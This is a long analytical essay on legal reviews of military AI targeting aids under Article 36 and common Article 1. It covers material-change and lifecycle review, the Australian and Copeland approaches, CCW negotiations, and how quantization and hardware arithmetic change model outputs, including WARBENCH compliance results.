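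Engineers should compare each version with the reference configuration, which was fully tested and reviewed, as well as the version before it. Otherwise small changes can add up unnoticed. If the reviewed model is wrong 2% of the time and five updates each add half a percentage point, the error rate reaches 4.5%. A rule that required a new review only when a single update added more than one point would never trigger one. The US Army's clause has an advantage here because it compares the fielded system with the one described in the original request.

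The U.S. Department of Defense would probably resist reopening a review on test results alone. It told SIPRI that poor technical performance does not generally make a weapon unlawful, and that forces are much more likely to stop using a bad weapon for practical reasons. This is convincing for a shell that fails to explode, since the gun crew will notice. But a recommender that starts mislabeling clinics may still produce long lists of plausible targets, so its users may have no practical reason to stop using it.

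These tests make the material-change threshold workable, but also more demanding than its wording suggests. Lawyers can ignore most updates only because engineers have tested all of them, including those expected to be harmless. Article 36 does not state this testing duty, but a state party could infer it from the obligation to determine whether a new item is lawful, since without a test the state may not know whether the item is new.

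The rule depends on someone making a change that triggers the tests. Buchan accepts that a system that can learn in service may develop behavior that its original tests did not reveal and that could break the law. Such a system can change without an update, so engineers would have to test it at regular intervals.

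## The case for review throughout a system's service life

Retesting an unmodified system is already close to lifecycle review, in which legal review starts during development and continues as long as the system is in service. Goussac and Liivoja (2026) explain in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* that a conventional review, done once at a fixed point, suits AI badly because its value depends on the weapon staying much the same afterward. A shell does, but companies increasingly supply military AI as a service and keep updating and retraining it while forces use it.

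An AI system can also get worse without any update. Goussac and Liivoja call such systems brittle because their performance may drop when conditions differ from those in the training data. Suppose a target recommender has learned to recognize enemy supply trucks partly because they drive in convoys at night. After six months of war, civilians start driving in night convoys for safety. The recommender now mislabels more of them, although its task, region and weights haven't changed. If only software modifications triggered a new review, this problem would not prompt one.

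Lifecycle oversight has plenty of support as a principle. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2025), an international expert commission on military AI wants legal compliance built in from the earliest stage of development and maintained throughout a system's life. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) want oversight to run from the initial concept to decommissioning. In their Perry World House article, Assaad and Dorsey make the same case for decision aids in particular. A government could endorse this principle without ever having a lawyer review the same system twice, so it matters a great deal who reviews what, and when.

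### Australia's commitment

Australia has made the clearest public commitment to continuing review. In its April 2024 guide to legal reviews, which Buchan quotes, it promises to extend the review of an autonomous weapon "from its inception, through acquisition and during its in-service use". In-service review is the main advance on Australia's earlier rule, which focused on the decisions leading up to entry into service.

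As written, the promise covers only autonomous weapon systems, which excludes decision aids such as a target recommender that leaves the choice to an analyst. Part III of the guide is broader and sets out extra legal analysis for new and emerging technology, with autonomous weapons as one example. A lawyer could use it for a decision aid, but it explains how to complete a weapons review and does not settle whether a decision aid needs one.

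The Australian forces planned to test this extra analysis for 12 to 24 months from March 2024, so the trial should have ended by the spring of 2026. The defense department's AI policy came out at about the same time. The Conversation's *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) says the policy reads "more like a statement of intent" but welcomes its commitment to Article 36 reviews of AI in weapon systems.

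Decision aids do get continuing checks under that policy. Cyber Daily quotes the policy as requiring risk controls at every stage of a technology's life, including "ongoing assurance and after-action evaluation". These checks apply to AI in general, but they are not necessarily legal reviews. After a strike, staff could find that the recommender had mislabeled a clinic, correct the map and keep using the software without anyone asking whether the army may lawfully do so.

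### Copeland's functional approach

The extra analysis in Part III comes from the work of Colonel Damian Copeland, who was the Australian Defence Force's director of operations and international law when it revised the guide. In his doctoral thesis, *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, Copeland concluded that the traditional review cannot determine whether an autonomous weapon is lawful. The traditional review mainly covers banned weapons and prohibited effects, and leaves distinction, proportionality and precautions to the commander. When software takes over part of the commander's work, someone has to check whether the software can do that part lawfully.

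Copeland therefore adds a "functional review", which he describes in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024). It can come before the traditional steps or, if engineers have added AI to an existing weapon, after them. The reviewer examines only the functions that the targeting rules regulate. In a target recommender, these would include labeling a building as military and estimating who is inside, but not the login screen. Copeland suggests eight elements, which would work roughly like this for the building label:

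1. Identify the rules that govern the function. Here they are distinction and the duty to verify targets.
2. Decide what standard of compliance those rules require, such as how often the software may label a school as a barracks.
3. Describe where and how forces will use the function. A headquarters with fifty analysts is a different setting from a forward unit with one laptop.
4. Obtain the technical and performance data for this function, since a score for the whole product may hide its weaknesses.
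5. Analyze the legal risk in each setting.
6. Determine how much human control lawful use requires, for instance a minimum time for checking each building.
7. Confirm which people are responsible for the result.
8. Identify any problems with reliability, predictability or explainability that create a legal risk.

The second element is the hardest, because humanitarian law does not specify an acceptable error rate. Engineers can find that the software mislabels two schools in a hundred, but the reviewer has to judge whether that rate is good enough given the checks that follow. Copeland also lets states add their own policies on matters such as human control, which may be stricter than the law.

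The data must include tests on realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations. Testers could show the recommender the same village in summer, under snow and after refugees arrive. Copeland expects that such tests may show that a function is lawful in one situation and unlawful in another.

Copeland designed the method for machines that carry out targeting functions themselves. A decision aid and its analyst carry out the function together, so a reviewer would have to test them together. Goussac and Liivoja recommend the approach for military AI in general. Copeland has also moved in that direction, with an article on Article 36 reviews across the "military AI assurance lifecycle" in a special issue listed by the Australian Army Research Centre.

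### What passes from one stage to the next

Copeland divides the lifecycle into three stages. In the informative stage, lawyers tell the designers what the law requires. For a target recommender, they might ask that it show the date and source of every report behind a suggestion, because analysts will need these to verify the target. Designers can add this feature much more easily at the start than once the product is finished.

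The designers' answers then have to reach the reviewer. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, from Australia's defense science organization, DSTG, describes one way to do this, though it is not government policy. Under this method, the contractor on a higher-risk project writes a plan for meeting the legal and ethical requirements, and the defense department uses the plan in its preparations, including Article 36 reviews. Copeland's Lawful by Design initiative would go further by having procurement agencies demand evidence of legal compliance when companies bid for a contract, according to Australian Defence Magazine.

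The determinative stage comes before forces use the system in armed conflict. The reviewer examines the contractor's documents and the test results, completes both the functional and the traditional steps, and decides whether the system is lawful. Under the Australian guide, the reviewer can find the system's use "generally lawful" and attach considerations for its users.

In the governance stage, the state monitors whether the system remains lawful in use. The people monitoring it need to know exactly what the reviewer approved. Participants in a 2023 expert meeting, whose report Buchan quotes, wanted users and their legal advisers to know the operating conditions, command arrangements and type of threat that the review had assumed. With that information, an adviser can tell whether a problem calls for another review or just for advice on the current operation.

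Copeland leaves the details to states. For a target recommender, the file that passes into the governance stage should record the tested configuration, its results in each scenario, and the error rates at which use must stop. Without the test results, a monitor has nothing to compare current results with.

Evidence from the system's use should also go back to the reviewer and the designers. In the convoy example, analysts might reject 5% of suggested trucks in the first month and 15% in the sixth, which would be a good reason to investigate. But analysts reject only the mistakes they notice. If they also mistake civilian convoys for military ones, the rejection rate will stay flat while the software gets worse, so a separate team would have to recheck a sample of the suggestions they accepted.

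### Lessons from cyber weapons

Lawyers have already had to review software that changes during a war. Developers often build a cyber weapon for one operation or target and then modify it as the target's network changes. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano draw on this experience in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) to conclude that lawyers may need to repeat their reviews, even during active fighting.

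They propose applying the *Tallinn Manual*'s standard to AI, so that significant changes trigger a new review but minor changes that do not affect the weapon's operational effects do not. They admit the boundary is difficult to draw in practice. Their position is close to Buchan's and usefully emphasizes effects. A one-line edit to a prompt would require review if it put more clinics on the target list, while a complete rewrite of the code would not if it left the recommendations unchanged.

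Vestner and Borgesano ask for more diligence when a system can learn, because nobody can fully predict what it will learn. They also point to proposals for a standard way of examining cyber tools, covering their design, technical features and performance. A standard examination would help with AI updates, since a reviewer could compare the results for two versions. Military laboratories could run the tests, much as "cyber ranges" let forces practice with cyber tools, but Vestner and Borgesano warn that reality is hard to simulate well in either field.

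One suggested model for the timing of reviews is Germany's practice. Germany reviews cyber tools while planning an operation and combines the review with the duty to take precautions. The military lawyers who advise the commander may then be able to do the review, with less formality than a ministry would require. They can act quickly and know where the tool will run and what is nearby.

The German model fits a decision aid less well than a cyber weapon. If developers build malware for one network, a lawyer who reviews the operation against that network has reviewed most of what the malware will do. A target recommender may serve hundreds of operations in a month, and the lawyer on each one sees only a few of its suggestions. American practice has the same limit. The United States evaluates a new weapon and then reviews each operation that uses it, according to an official statement quoted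 in CCDCOE's *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*. Someone would still have to combine the results from all the operations to see whether the recommender was deteriorating.

### Advisers inside defense firms

Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, are most concerned about time. Models in the field benefit from retraining on fresh data from the war zone, but testing and verifying a model can take longer than building the next version. Suppose a firm finishes a new version of a target recommender every four weeks, and testing each one fully takes six. If one team tests every version in turn, the thirteenth, ready in week 48, will not be fully tested until week 78. If the team always tests the newest version instead, it will skip every third one.

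Wood and Hamilton argue against waiting to start a review until the product is ready for use, because the officials who buy the system fall far behind the technology and any defect they find forces the firm to rework every later version built on the faulty one. Wood and Hamilton do not think simply cutting rules is the answer, since many that look unnecessary exist because of past accidents, some of them deadly.

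Wood and Hamilton propose that the United States and other NATO countries place legal and operational advisers inside defense firms. Each firm would decide when to ask for advice, and the advisers would have no oversight powers. Review would then run alongside development. They expect this to help with American legal review, policy review and testing, because all three rely on the same evidence.

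Advisers could help well before there is anything to review. Suppose engineers plan to retrain the recommender on recent drone footage. The legal adviser might notice that the footage shows hardly any schools in use, and the operational adviser might add that units will mostly use the software at night. The firm could then collect better footage before training, when the correction would take days instead of months.

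Wood and Hamilton's proposal would mainly save the time that firms lose to late legal advice and redesign. The advisers would not make a six-week test any shorter, and Wood and Hamilton accept that no bureaucratic reform can remove the basic difficulty of testing machine learning quickly. Firms could run more of the tests during development, but the final version would still need its own, because small changes to the data or the training can significantly alter how a model behaves.

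Placing legal advisers inside companies would also work better at some than at others. An adviser at a firm that builds targeting software could influence the software's data, its prompts and what analysts see on the screen. But the language model inside that software may come from another company that trained it for millions of civilian customers, and the adviser would have little say over that training.

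### What the treaty text requires

Buchan would require another review only after a material change. He rejects continuous review and names Australia's guide and an article that Copeland co-wrote as examples of it. The text of Article 36 supports him well. It requires a state to assess, during study, development, acquisition and adoption, whether using the item would be lawful. All four stages come before or at entry into service, and the text does not list use as a separate stage that requires review.

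Goussac and Liivoja reply that the duty rests on common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions as well as Article 36. Common Article 1 requires states to ensure respect for humanitarian law, which they interpret as a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent violations. Its wording is not limited to new items or to the period before use. It is also not limited to weapons, means and methods, so it could cover a decision aid even if Article 36 does not. And it binds the United States and Israel, which are not parties to the Protocol.

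Buchan accepts only a narrow duty under common Article 1, to review a weapon before it reaches the battlefield. But his reason is that states must keep their forces from deploying weapons that would break the law, and it would be strange if this duty ended on delivery. An army can't rely on last year's approval once it learns that its recommender has begun to label clinics as barracks. Common Article 1 therefore supports a duty to watch for such problems and act on them, although "reasonable steps" is too vague to establish how often a state's lawyers must check.

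Civilian regulators face a similar problem under the EU's AI Act, which does not apply to military systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for research into continuous monitoring that would inform periodic reassessments, so that a system that keeps learning would not need repeated full recertification. It also points out that no standard or guidance explicitly states whether detecting a serious shift in behavior should trigger the review required after a substantial modification. A defense ministry could fill the same gap in its own rules by having engineers monitor the system constantly and lawyers reassess it at set intervals, or sooner if the monitoring results exceed a limit.

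In practice, lifecycle review would require little more work from lawyers than a well-run material-change rule. The two approaches differ when circumstances change but the software does not, as with the civilian convoys. Under Buchan's test, a state would have no clear reason to reopen the review, although the danger to civilians is as great as if a bad update had caused it. Lifecycle review handles this case better, even if its legal basis is less settled.

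### The advisers' independence

Advisers who spend a year working with a company's engineers may start to share the engineers' deadlines and optimism. If they then help prepare the evidence for the legal review, the reviewer may receive the company's sales pitch in legal terms. McClelland warned two decades ago, in a passage Buchan quotes, that outside suppliers "may well make impressive assertions concerning accuracy, effects, or even legality".

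Wood and Hamilton's proposal avoids part of this problem because the advisers do not approve anything. The state still conducts its own review. The advisers' lack of oversight powers may help, since engineers are more likely to discuss a bad test result with someone who cannot delay the contract.

The company's discretion is harder to defend because a firm that has found a serious flaw may be the least willing to ask for advice about it. Goussac and Liivoja note that fear of liability can also keep a company from sharing its data with the state. An adviser bound by the firm's confidentiality rules could know about a flaw that is unknown to the government's reviewer.

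A duty to report everything to the ministry would solve that problem but might stop engineers from talking to the adviser. It would be better to keep the advice confidential and require the firm by contract to hand over all its test results, including the failures. The reviewer could then judge the system without depending on the adviser's account. The ministry should also bar advisers from reviewing products they have worked on. Britain's reviewing lawyers, who sit outside the services' chains of command, are a good model for official reviewers.

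### Whether anyone would say no

A review that never ends gives officials many chances to put off rejecting a system. Early in development, they can expect the next version to fix the problem. Once the system is in service, they can argue that commanders depend on it. At each point, imposing another condition looks more reasonable than rejecting the system.

Goussac and Liivoja think a sound review should identify the circumstances in which forces can use a system lawfully, instead of giving a single verdict based on its design. That makes sense for a recommender that is good at finding vehicles and bad at judging buildings. But if a reviewer adds a condition after every failure, analysts may end up with more instructions than they can follow under fire.

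Supporters of lifecycle review still allow for a system to be refused. Copeland's determinative stage requires a decision on legality before forces use the system in armed conflict, and later monitoring does not replace that decision. In their earlier Lieber Institute article, Goussac and Liivoja argue that if reviewers find the normal or expected use unlawful, that finding should override any advice in favor of using the system. If reviewers find the use lawful, decision-makers can still reject the system on technical, ethical or other grounds.

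Buchan does not support continuous review, but he makes it easier for a reviewer to reject an AI system by expecting the technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that it is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, and strict conditions would be impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may conclude that forces cannot use the system at all. A lack of good evidence could be enough for that conclusion, without proof that the system is dangerous.

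These answers are convincing for the period before the system enters service, but less so afterward. Copeland's outline of the governance stage provides for monitoring without naming anyone who can withdraw approval. A one-time review has the same gap and also lacks monitoring. Formal rejections seem to be rare under existing procedures anyway.

A state could deal with this by giving each approval an end date. If approval for the recommender expired after six months, officials who wanted to keep using it would have to produce current test results. If they had none, the software would go out of use without anyone ordering it. Headquarters would need a fallback, such as an earlier version that still passes the tests or enough analysts to do the work by hand. Without one, the reviewer would face heavy pressure to extend the approval whatever the results were.

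## The case that national reviews are not enough

The official who decides on that extension works for the government that wants to keep using the software, and no outside body can overrule the decision. Critics of national reviews see this as the basic problem. They want states to agree on international rules for AI in targeting, and some want those rules in place before software suggests any more targets.

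The British campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty rule, set out much of the argument in a 2016 briefing paper. Several governments had suggested that better weapons reviews could address concerns about autonomous weapons. Article 36 supported better reviews but argued that the decision to accept such weapons should not rest solely with the states that might acquire them.

The group Article 36 has since taken a similar position on decision aids. Its 2026 statement, *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, calls on states to stop using AI to recommend targets until international rules exist. Those rules would keep AI from becoming the main basis for decisions to kill and let people keep their personal data out of targeting systems. States would also have to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm results.

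### Every state judges its own systems

A ministry that finds its targeting software unlawful gives up a capability that its enemies may keep. Policymakers may therefore resist regulating alone, as Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025). Suppose two hostile armies both require analysts to spend ten minutes checking each suggested target. If one army cuts the time to two minutes, the same staff can check five times as many. The other army's reviewer can still insist on ten minutes, but the enemy may then attack faster. Both governments might prefer a shared minimum, but neither government's lawyers can impose it on the other.

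Article 36 of the Protocol provides no outside check on a state's conclusions, and governments keep most reviews secret. No inspector can demand the error rate of a ministry's target-recommendation software, or even find out whether a lawyer has examined it. By contrast, states that join the treaty banning chemical weapons accept international inspections.

National standards also differ. The campaigners warned in 2016 of narrow interpretations and inconsistent outcomes, and the published procedures support this warning. German and Dutch reviewers treat reliability differently, and an American reviewer may never see a decision aid. These differences matter most when allies fight together. For example, one country's lawyers might approve a recommender only for finding vehicles, while its ally uses the same software, unreviewed, to find buildings. If the ally shares its target list, the first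 country's aircraft may attack buildings that its own lawyers would not have let the software suggest.

Governments disagree about whether such differences are a problem. At a UN meeting in September 2026, Austria warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to a machine transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Russia told the same meeting that states should decide for themselves how people control such weapons.

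### Many recommendations at speed

A weapons review examines one item, and the rules on targeting apply to one attack at a time. But some of the danger comes from the number of attacks and the short time between them. Blanchard and Bruun point out that faster decisions can expose civilians to more attacks before a force obtains better information or discovers that civilians are present.

A force that attacks faster can also hit more wrong targets before it discovers a mistake. Suppose a recommender confuses the gas tanks behind bakeries with fuel depots, one in every 100 targets that analysts approve is a bakery, and damage assessments take two days to reveal the problem. In that time, a force that attacks three targets a day will have made six attacks and will probably not have hit a bakery. A force that attacks 300 a day will have made 600 attacks and hit about six bakeries. The software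 and its error rate are the same in both cases, so a test of the software alone would not show the difference.

It may also be hard to establish who was responsible. Blanchard and Bruun warn that relying on AI early in the targeting process can obscure how a later decision to attack was made. In the bakery case, investigators might have to trace a mistake through the training data, the target list, the analyst's check and the choice of weapon. Blanchard and Bruun think the effect of decision aids on accountability needs more study.

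The campaigners' 2026 statement makes the stronger claim that the pattern so far has been more attacks with "scant human evaluation", but it gives no figures to support this. Their argument about volume is still sound, because it does not depend on the software being less accurate than people.

### A good test record without an explanation

Buchan's worry that an unexplained test record could be luck is also a statistical one. If a model labels 300 test buildings without a mistake, engineers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%, because a model that was wrong 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of getting all 300 right. This holds only if the buildings the model labels in use resemble those in the test.

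The model may have learned to identify military buildings in the test region by their high walls. If family homes in the next region also have high walls, the 300 correct answers are almost no evidence of how it will perform there. Engineers who knew that the model relied on high walls could predict this failure.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that if developers keep adjusting a model until it does well in one test area, it may get worse elsewhere, even in environments its training data included. For example, a weapon trained on many kinds of terrain but tested only in temperate parts of Europe may do badly in the tropics. The researchers complain that no binding standards govern how states design, test or deploy military AI. Their proposed criteria for closer oversight would cover AI that advises on lethal force, whether or not a person supervises it, and they list Project Maven among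 the existing systems of concern.

An explanation of how the model works would help, but a ministry can also test the model again in the new region without one. But a war may start somewhere the ministry has little footage of, and commanders may want the software on the first day.

### What defenders of national review reply

Defenders of national review can point to efforts to bring standards closer together, but these would do little about a government that doesn't want to review its systems well. In 2022, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States submitted a paper to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons that set out principles and good practices. France has proposed that states exchange their review procedures. Both ideas would help a government that wants to do good reviews but lacks experience. Comparing procedures, however, would not show whether a state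 followed its own in a particular case.

A better reply is that a treaty would need national reviews to apply it. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the Geneva experts' December draft, would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Somebody would still have to test each weapon and decide whether it complies, and the draft itself calls for national legal reviews. This is a good argument against replacing reviews with a treaty, but the campaigners never proposed that.

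The United States also objects to any binding rules. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, it argued that a non-binding document would be easier to update as technology and military practice change, and that states could apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if forces use them properly. The point about updates has some merit for software that changes every few weeks, but a treaty could set the limits, such as a minimum standard of human checking, and leave the test methods to an annex that states revise more often.

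### The Geneva talks at the end of 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and a separate protocol for each kind of weapon it regulates. Each protocol binds only the states that join it. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

The CCW's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems finished three years of work on 4 September 2026. Its report set out agreed elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. To reach consensus, the chair had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters the day before because some delegations objected that the word "shall" sounded like a treaty, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session. Under the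 December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully.

Most governments wanted to go further than national reviews. On 29 October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee voted for a resolution urging the CCW's parties to start negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China. A group of seven countries not led by a great power, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed a slower timetable with a draft by 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

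The CCW's review conference met in Geneva in November and did not agree to negotiate a treaty. It told the experts to draw up an instrument by consensus and report in 2028, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, and will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027.

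News reports differ on who prevented a stronger result. An article reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) names the United States among the opponents of a treaty mandate. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) relays a *Guardian* report that blames Russian objections. Both may be right, since either country could have blocked the mandate alone.

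### Decision aids and legal reviews in the Geneva text

The September report treats an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and fatally attack a target without an operator intervening, according to 日本時事新聞. The report excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing. It therefore does not cover a recommender whose suggestions analysts check before an officer orders a strike.

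The wording may cover some decision aids indirectly. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon, but the final version requires only that they operate together. Aurel Sari's EJIL: Talk! post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that this could bring in sensors and analysis tools that merely might feed information to an autonomous weapon. They might then need an Article 36 review as parts of a weapon system. Under this reading, a recommender that sometimes serves analysts and sometimes sends coordinates to autonomous drones could be covered. However, the chair said that the new wording meant the same as the old, and Sari thinks it is unclear whether states intended the wider result.

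Legal reviews have a firmer place in the negotiations. The December draft said that states "should" conduct them and encouraged states to share their practices voluntarily. It also called for a review of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or what effects it is expected to have. This resembles the material-change rule, but applies only to autonomous weapons. Armenia welcomed the inclusion of legal reviews in the revised draft of 3 September, where they had been kept. Austria later complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, so the December wording may have changed.

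The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots said in *Box IV* (2026) that it wanted the section on reviews to become binding. But Türkiye said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument, according to another United Nations transcript.

Blanchard and Bruun say states could add decision aids to the existing CCW talks on autonomous weapons, set up a separate process or take no specific approach. They recommend that states consider whether a separate process is needed. Using the CCW talks would build on a decade of work on human control, but it would also give governments another subject to disagree on. Vestner and Cleobury (2026) write in *AI in the Military Domain* that a newer UN forum covers military uses of AI more broadly. That forum might suit decision aids better.

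### What better national procedure could fix

A determined government could deal with several of the critics' objections on its own. It could approve a model only for regions where engineers have tested it. It could also limit the effects of speed by capping the number of attacks on a new type of target until the first damage assessments come back. In the bakery example, a cap of ten attacks would probably have prevented most of the six mistaken strikes, although commanders would have lost some of the speed that was the reason for buying the software.

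The campaigners have also worked with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic to draw lessons from how other fields regulate risk. They suggest involving several professions in a review, publishing some results and starting a new review automatically when evidence of harm appears. They also want independent bodies to enforce compliance and politicians to answer for the outcome. A parliamentary committee with security clearance could do some of this without revealing secrets to an enemy. This would make a government accountable to its own citizens, but not to the people living where it uses the software to find targets.

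One state's reviews cannot make another state review its own systems, or stop an enemy from cutting the time its analysts spend on each target. A government can set an example, but others may not follow it. A reviewer also cannot settle whether software should put people on target lists at all, because the reviewer applies existing law, which does not prohibit the practice as such. The reviewer may therefore have to approve a system that is accurate enough and has proper human checks. A government could ban such systems for its own forces, but only an agreement among states could ban them more widely.

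That agreement would have to be binding, cover decision aids and give outsiders a way to check compliance. The Geneva talks have not secured any of these. Even the December draft left investigations of possible violations to each state's internal procedures. Checking software from outside would also be harder than counting missiles, because technicians could replace a model the day after an inspector confirmed it was running on a server.

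## How far hardware, quantization and fine-tuning change what a model does

Replacing a decision aid's model can clearly change what the aid recommends, but the effects of modifying the same model are harder to predict. An army might store the model's weights in fewer bits, run it on another chip or train it further on military data. Researchers have measured the effects of all three changes, mostly on civilian tasks. The results range from no changes in more than 200,000 answers to an image classifier that became useless.

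### How quantization rounds the weights

Most language models come with weights stored as 16-bit numbers. Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value on a short list. The list can have up to 256 values at 8 bits but only 16 at 4 bits, so 4-bit rounding is much coarser.

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 1.27 and the values on the list are evenly spaced on both sides of zero. At 8 bits there are 127 steps between zero and 1.27, so each step is 0.01. A weight of 0.337 is 33.7 steps from zero and rounds to 34 steps, or 0.34. At 4 bits there are only seven steps, each about 0.181. The same weight is 1.86 steps from zero and rounds to two steps, or about 0.363. The error grows from less than 1% of the weight to nearly 8%, and any weight within about 0.09 of zero becomes zero.

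A model works mainly by multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. Suppose the weights are 0.337, 0.62 and −0.5, and every input is 1. The total is 0.457 with the original weights, 0.46 with weights rounded to 8 bits and about 0.363 with weights rounded to 4 bits. If a program flags a building whenever the total reaches 0.4, the 4-bit version does not flag a building that the other two versions flag. Real models add up thousands of such products, and many of the rounding errors cancel out.

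A single very large weight can make the rounding of nearby weights less accurate. If the largest weight were 12.7, a weight of 0.337 would round to 0.3 at 8 bits and to zero at 4 bits. Engineers therefore divide the weights into small groups, often of 64 or 128, and give each group its own scale. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024) report in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* that rounding each weight to the nearest value works poorly at 4 bits, and that a method called GPTQ reduces the damage by using sample data to adjust the weights. Two 4-bit copies of one model made in different ways can therefore have different weights and give different answers.

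### Why another chip can give another answer

Moving a model to another chip doesn't change its stored weights, but it can change the arithmetic. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a common 16-bit format. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, their sum is large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1 again. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same total.

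Graphics chips (GPUs) split long sums into pieces and calculate the pieces at the same time. The split can depend on the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size (how many requests the server handles together). The same model on the same server could therefore give an analyst a slightly different answer at a busy hour than at a quiet one.

A tiny difference between two runs of a language model can grow as the model writes. It produces one word or piece of a word at a time, and in its most predictable setting it always picks the most likely one. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model picked "have" instead. Each later word then followed from a different text, and the two answers could diverge further.

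Software that scores and sorts cases has a similar weak point at its cut-off. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, express the condition as a formula. If *s* is the original score, *t* is the cut-off and *δ* is the shift caused by different arithmetic, a decision can change only if

|*s* − *t*| ≤ |*δ*|.

If the cut-off is 0.700 and scores shift by −0.002, a building that scored 0.701 drops to 0.699 and leaves the list, while one that scored 0.850 stays on it. The number of decisions that change depends on the size of the shifts and on how many cases lie near the cut-off. The list grows if all the shifts are upward, but if they go in both directions, some buildings join as others leave.

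### WARBENCH: legal compliance on a laptop

Of these measurements, only *WARBENCH* (March 2026) tests models on military decisions and the law of war. Its 136 scenarios come from real conflicts since 1945, with countries, places and people disguised. The researchers reduced long wars to local engagements and added legal problems, such as human shields or a military objective next to a protected building. They discarded scenarios that the open models appeared to have memorized.

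Each model had to recommend a course of action. Three experts in military law turned the legal principles into checklists, and three AI judges (GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2) used them to decide by majority vote whether each recommendation was lawful. The compliance score is the number of lawful decisions divided by the number of times a legal constraint applied. A separate score for decision quality, from 0 to 1, covers target choice, allocation of forces, timing and protection of the force's own troops.

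The researchers tested nine models. The six large ones, run on their makers' online services, scored between 75.6% and 92.0% for compliance. The researchers ran the three small ones, with roughly three to four billion weights each, on a gaming laptop at 16-, 8- and 4-bit precision.

| Model | Compliance, 16 bits | Compliance, 8 bits | Compliance, 4 bits | Decision quality, 16 / 8 / 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
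| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 27.0% | 14.5% | 0.19 / 0.18 / 0.15 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 23.5% | 12.0% | 0.22 / 0.18 / 0.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 19.0% | 7.5% | 0.17 / 0.15 / 0.10 |

Llama-3.2-3B had the lowest score at every precision. When the law limited its choices, about 31% of its recommendations were lawful at 16 bits but only 7–8% at 4 bits, a 76% drop in compliance. Its decision quality fell by 41%. The other two models also lost a larger share of their compliance than of their decision quality, and the researchers conclude that compression damages legal and ethical safeguards faster than general ability. The 4-bit version of Llama was faster, making a decision in 17 seconds instead of 27.

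These results are alarming, but they are weak evidence about a model an army might sensibly use. The small models were already very poor at 16 bits, often approving strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects them. A reviewer should reject such a model at any precision, and a better one might lose much less performance at lower precision.

Using AI judges is a smaller problem. In a check on a small sample of 27 scenarios, five AI models agreed with human experts 88.9% of the time on average when they used the checklists, and 71.1% without them. Occasional mistakes would not easily explain a fall from 31.0% to 7.5%, unless the judges were much harsher on the muddled answers that a 4-bit model may write.

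The losses at 8 bits are the hardest to explain, because most other research finds much smaller ones. All three models lost 11.5 or 12 points between 16 and 8 bits, and about as much again between 8 and 4. WARBENCH used one software library, bitsandbytes, for all its quantization. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) used the same library on other small models and usually found losses of 1% to 4% on ordinary tasks, though one 8-bit model lost 17% at judging whether film reviews were positive. Quantization may harm legal judgment more than other abilities, or something particular to the WARBENCH set-up may have made the losses larger. Finding out which would require repeating the test with another quantization method. WARBENCH also did not quantize any large model.

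### Smaller losses in larger models

In the largest comparison, Kurtić and colleagues found that quantization did little damage. They ran more than 500,000 evaluations on versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. On the harder of two sets of academic tests, the 8-bit versions kept between 97.3% and 101.5% of the original scores, though the results above 100% are probably due to chance. At 4 bits, the largest model kept 98.9% and the smallest 96.1%. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) calls the study the most comprehensive evaluation of quantization to date, but warns that results may not carry over to other platforms and model designs.

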